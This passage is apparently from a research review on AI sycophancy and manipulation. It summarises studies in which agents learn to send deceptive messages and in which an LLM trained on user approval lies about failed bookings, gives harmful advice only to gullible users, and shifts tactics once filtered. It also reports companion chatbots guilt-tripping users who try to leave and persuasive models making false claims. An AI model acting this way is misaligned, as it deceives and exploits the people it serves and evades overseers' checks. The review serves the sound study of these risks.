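The profile alone raised the rate in all 14 models, from an increase of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could leave profiles out when a task requires correcting the user. They also recommend drawing raters from a wider range of people and rebalancing preference data so it does not reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

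Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty whenever the model agrees with a user who is wrong. In the 60% example, the smallest penalty that works is 0.41, which exactly cancels the reward gap and leaves the odds of agreeing unchanged. This prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove any the model already had. The developer also needs to know when users are wrong and to detect agreement reliably, even when it is only implied. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them.

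Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method, adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the preference model reads before it scores a reply. The model's choices became more truthful, but it still did much worse than an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

### Too much responsiveness or the wrong kind

Models may flatter people because their drive to answer and adapt to them is too strong. If so, developers should weaken that drive. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues seems to support this. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading instructions emphasised either a value, such as responsiveness, or its opposite. Emphasising responsiveness rather than its opposite led to 3.7 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. For supportiveness, the difference was 6.0 points.

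But the researchers had picked 20 values because they were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Some of the instructions also defined the value as agreement. The instructions for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised answers that challenged the user. The experiment therefore shows how easily a developer can reward agreement while intending to reward attentiveness, but not that attentiveness itself leads to agreement.

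The alternative diagnosis is that a sycophantic model responds to signs of approval instead of what the person means and needs. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" wants the model to check. A model that apologises at once is reacting to the person's displeasure and ignoring the question. A sad person who asks whether the Earth is flat needs kindness and a true answer. In the tests of 14 models, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for those who seemed open to it. How a user seemed likely to take a correction affected whether the models gave one, when it should have affected only how they gave it.

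This second diagnosis fits the evidence better. The training calculation depends only on a reward for agreement, and works just as well for a model that understands its users poorly. Understanding also doesn't require agreement, since a model can restate someone's view to their satisfaction and then explain why it is wrong. But the worry about excess is justified for one version of the drive. The listening term that Eccles and colleagues added to their agents' objective rewards any change in behaviour after a message, so it would reward an agent for dropping a correct answer when someone objected.

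A direct test would compare how often two models give in to users, after training both to work out what users mean equally well but rewarding one for approval and the other for how things turn out for the user. None of these studies did that, and rewarding outcomes would be hard. Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but it may take months to learn whether advice to apologise saved a friendship. Replacing approval with a judgement of what people need also creates a different risk, because a model that is confident it knows their needs may start to overrule them.

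## How influence on others turns into manipulation

Unlike a sycophantic model, which defers to people, a manipulative model gets people to defer to it. It can do this with the same skills that make an agent responsive, such as noticing how someone reacts and learning which words influence them. Some researchers have trained agents to seek influence, hoping this would teach the agents to communicate.

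### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent for its effect on other agents' actions. Agent k's reward is αe + βc, where e is what it earns from the task, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. When the influence comes from messages,

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D\big(\,p(a_j \mid m_k, s_j)\;\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big)$$

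The first distribution gives the probability that agent j takes each action a in situation s after receiving message m from k. The second is j's average behaviour over all the messages k might have sent. D is the KL divergence between them. Eccles's listening term rewards the listener when a message changes its behaviour, but here the reward goes to the speaker.

Suppose the dock robot is choosing between a left and a right crate, and the worker uses two signals equally often. After one signal the robot picks the left crate 90% of the time, and after the other it does so 10% of the time, so on average it is split 50/50. The first signal then earns the worker

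$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The signal scores 0.37 nats whether it sends the robot to the right crate or the wrong one.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward on groups of five agents in two games where each agent earns a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. The table gives each group's total reward at the end of training.

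| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Paid for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Paid for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Paid for influence through actions, as estimated by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |

Every version of the influence reward beat ordinary learning. In Cleanup, the agents that sent messages did best when they were rewarded only for the influence of those messages. One agent that had no message channel developed its own code. It moved only when going after an apple, so its neighbours could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their view.

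Eccles and colleagues tried the same reward on their own tasks and found no benefit. None of 50 pairs learned to communicate usefully about the digits, and the reward made no significant difference in Treasure Hunt. They suggest that if a listener reacts most strongly to one symbol, the speaker gets the most influence by sending that symbol whatever digit it sees, so the reward gives it no incentive to send different symbols for different digits.

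### Why influence might have to be useful

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent can influence others in uncooperative ways through its physical actions. A robot parked in a doorway, for example, changes everybody's route. They argue that messages are different because nothing compels a listener to act on them. The listener in their experiments learns its actions only from its own task reward, so it should learn to ignore messages that don't help it, and a speaker must send useful messages to gain influence. In their games, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers add that the argument may fail in one-off encounters, where a liar doesn't risk losing future influence.

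To resist manipulation, a listener needs more than repeated encounters with the speaker. It has to be able to tell that a message harmed it, and it needs time to adapt before the harm is done. It also must not have habits that the speaker can exploit, such as believing anyone who sounds like a teammate.

Even a listener that meets all these conditions learns only whether heeding messages pays on average. Suppose that heeding a true signal gains the robot 1 and heeding a false one costs it 4. If a share h of the signals are true, the robot gains by listening as long as

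$$h - 4(1-h) > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad h > 0.8$$

The worker can therefore lie almost one time in five without losing the robot's attention, and she can save her lies for the crates she wants to steal. Krebs and Dawkins see animal signals similarly, as a means of managing the receiver.

### A selfish agent on a trusting team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of agents to share what they saw, then put a selfish agent among them. The other agents, which received its messages, could not adapt. In two of the three tasks, six agents had to visit every free square of a map, or of its right-hand side, and an agent earned a reward for each square it reached first. In the third, 16 agents each had to reach a goal without colliding.

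The researchers then replaced one team member with an agent trained only to maximize its own reward, keeping the others unchanged while it learned. Finally, they let the team resume training. The table shows the average reward per agent.

| | Whole map | Right-hand side | Reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team on its own | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team with a silent selfish agent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
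| Silent selfish agent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Team with a selfish agent that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Selfish agent that sends messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Team after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Selfish agent after the team has retrained | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in each task, raising it from well below its teammates' rewards to far above them. To find out what the agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an honest agent's surroundings from its messages. The network produced false surroundings when given the selfish agent's messages. The teammates wrongly estimated which squares the group had already covered, which left more squares for the selfish agent.

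The agent learned to deceive without being trained to, because it maximised only its own reward. When the agents did not compete for the same squares, its messages made no difference to anyone's performance. This fits cheap-talk theory, since the agent had a reason to mislead the others only when it gained from their loss.

The last two rows support the argument that listeners will stop heeding harmful messages once they can adapt. But Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training the selfish agent and the listeners together for future work, so the results cover only one round of adaptation and don't show whether a selfish agent that kept learning would find new ways to mislead them.

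### Judging a speaker by what it does

A team might also protect itself without retraining. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, compared two defences on the map-covering task, with three cooperative agents and one selfish one. The first is a filter that learns what honest messages normally look like and rejects unusual ones. The second has each agent model the others. An agent works out what it would do if it saw what a teammate reports seeing, then checks whether the teammate's action is about as good. It trusts that teammate's messages less after each mismatch and more after each match.

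The two defences worked about equally well at first. The team then retrained alongside the selfish agent, which changed the team's own messages. The filter became ineffective because honest messages no longer looked like the ones it had learned from. The defence that modelled other agents kept working because it relied on whether reports and actions matched, not on how messages looked. Its main fault was distrusting honest teammates, which it did more often than it trusted the selfish agent.

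This defence requires much knowledge about the speaker. The agents all had the same policy, or at least access to one another's, so each could work out what an honest teammate would do. They also had to report what they saw in a readable form, and the researchers assumed that some outside authority could verify every agent's location. A liar that acted as if its lies were true would presumably pass the check, although it might then fail to get the squares it was lying for. A person talking to a chatbot has none of these advantages. They can't work out what an honest model would have said, and often don't see what the model does.

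### Training on users' approval

Developers cannot retrain the public, and although people do learn from being misled, they often learn only after the harm is done. Meanwhile, a model that trains on their reactions is learning too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this situation. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

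Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, simulated users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Admitting the failure tended to earn bad ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In another, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoyed it if they did, so the model learned to leave out the risks. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted it to.

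In each setting, a condition that the argument for useful influence relies on does not hold. The person booking a flight could not see the failed tool call, so they could not notice the lie. The smoker would rate the conversation long before any illness appeared. The people in the therapy conversations tended to reward whoever told them what they wanted to hear.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only a small share of vulnerable users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and gave harmful advice only to them.

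A small calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose harmful advice raises the approval rate from 20% to 90% among vulnerable users and lowers it from 80% to 10% among the rest. A model that can't tell them apart loses by giving it, because the average change is

$$0.02 \times 0.7 - 0.98 \times 0.7 \approx -0.67$$

A model that gives the harmful response only to vulnerable users gains 0.02 × 0.7, or 0.014. The gain is small, but nothing in the training signal opposes it. The behaviour is also hard to spot. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In the experiments, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

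Williams and colleagues tried adding standard safety data to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, though it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

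When the researchers let one of the trained models reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A developer checking this reasoning for bad intent might have seen what looked like concern for the user.

The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the rules that made some of them reward harm. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can produce if such users exist, but not how many there are. The researchers also found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

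### Persuading people about politics

Most experiments with real people have tested models instructed to persuade. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

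A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Giving the model a person's views and background, or training it on such information, made it only slightly more persuasive, by less than half a point on average.

Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide information and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically, worked less well than this basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

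Many of those claims were false. The researchers used a model with web search to grade the accuracy of 466,769 of them, after checking its grades against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% as accurate overall, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that figure.

| Change | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o in place of an older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
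| Open models send the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models train on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama model told to use made-up information instead of facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product. A model that has to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones or includes unchecked ones, and the listener can't tell them apart. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The third row shows that greater persuasiveness and accuracy need not move together, though it includes no method that improved both.

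Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive conditions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Under those conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. In a nine-minute conversation, a new claim would come every 24 seconds, too fast to check.

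Experiments on elections gave similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about six minutes of conversation moved support in the American experiment by nearly four points out of 100, considerably more than video advertisements usually do. The models again relied mainly on facts and evidence, and *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that they were much less persuasive when told not to make factual claims. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

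Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but this did not make them immune (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing that the speaker is a machine may not protect people either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policy moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Most people who saw a label naming an AI as the author believed it (94.6%), but the label did not significantly weaken the messages' effect.

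Suspicion about a speaker's motives seems to make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in people who were warned that ChatGPT was politically biased. But in that experiment, ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists and had been instructed not to make up evidence, so the warning made people resist arguments that were probably sound. Like the agents that distrusted honest teammates, people who become more suspicious in general lose some good information along with the bad.

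The participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics. Outside an experiment, many people would not spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about immigration. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive, more accurate or both.

### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many make more money the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first confirmed that people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 11% to 23% of conversations across three collections, and the figure passed 50% for some of the longest conversations.

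The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and they recorded the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer, some hinted at something the user would miss, and in others the companion acted out holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a mental wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. It never used these tactics, so a chatbot can be friendly without them. The audit does not establish whether the other companies designed this behaviour, trained it by rewarding long sessions, or left their models to imitate clingy characters in fiction.

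In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics taken from the apps.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time in the chat, seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
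| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the other tactics drew replies partly by making people angry. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, even after the chatbot had described grabbing them.

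In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. They recognised all five tactics as more manipulative than a plain reply. Grabbing and neediness made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint, which had kept people longest, made no significant difference, even though they noticed the manipulation. If companies keep whatever retains users without driving them away, they will keep the hint.

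An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. But the result matters for designing a communicative drive, because an agent that finds answering worthwhile in itself loses something whenever a person leaves. It therefore has a motive to prevent goodbyes even if its developer earns nothing from longer sessions. A developer could reduce this motive by rewarding the agent for answering when addressed, but not for being addressed more often.

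### Telling manipulation from informing

Researchers use the word "manipulation" for different things, and three of their approaches classify ordinary cases differently. Blumenkamp and Prorok apply it to an agent that sends false information for its own benefit. Noukhovitch and colleagues, whose sender and receiver had targets on a circle, apply it to messages that draw the receiver away from its own target. De Freitas and colleagues look for emotional appeals, made after a person has clearly decided to leave, that exploit vulnerability to try to override the decision. This is a special case of the broader idea that manipulation bypasses or exploits someone's judgement.

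| Case | Says something false | Leaves the listener worse off | Bypasses or exploits judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent misreports the map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser makes an honest mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friend lies to get someone to see a doctor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot mentions only the facts that support a delusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companion hints that it has one more thing to say | Not necessarily | Slightly | Yes |

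The last column matches common usage best, but it is also the hardest to measure. Researchers can't directly observe whether a message engaged someone's judgement or bypassed it, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

One sign is whether listeners become more accurate. If x* is the right answer, a message improves the listener's belief by

$$G = \ln p_{\text{after}}(x^*) - \ln p_{\text{before}}(x^*)$$

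When the worker's signal moves the robot from 50% to 90% confidence in the left crate, G is 0.59 if left is correct and −1.61 if it is wrong. Suppose signals like this one are right 90% of the time, as the robot's new confidence implies. The average gain is then 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.37, which equals the influence reward. If the signals are right only half the time, the average gain is −0.51, but the influence reward is still 0.37 as long as the robot keeps trusting them. Influence therefore equals information only when listeners trust a speaker exactly as much as the speaker deserves. A developer who knows the right answers could reward G instead. But many questions that people discuss with AI systems have no agreed answer. For those, the best available substitute is to check the claims along the way, as Hackenburg's team did.

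A second sign of manipulation is that a speaker's advice changes with the listener's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues gave their trained model two users who differed only in character, and it gave harmful advice to the gullible one. A tester could do the same with any model. Some differences in advice would be legitimate, since a beginner needs a simpler explanation than an expert, but a listener's gullibility doesn't justify recommending a drug. The tester has to guess which weaknesses to vary, and may miss one that the model has learned to respond to.

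People's behavior afterwards also helps show whether they were manipulated. Those who kept saying they wanted to leave the companion, but stayed without enjoying it more, were acting against their stated wishes. For political persuasion, researchers could show people which claims were false and then ask for their opinion again. People persuaded by the sound arguments should mostly keep their new opinion, while people who were misled should move back toward their old one.

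These signs work best as tests kept out of training. When the developers in the booking simulation filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the harmful behaviour that remained was the kind that model had failed to detect. Training a model on G or any of the other measures would likewise reward influence that the measure missed.
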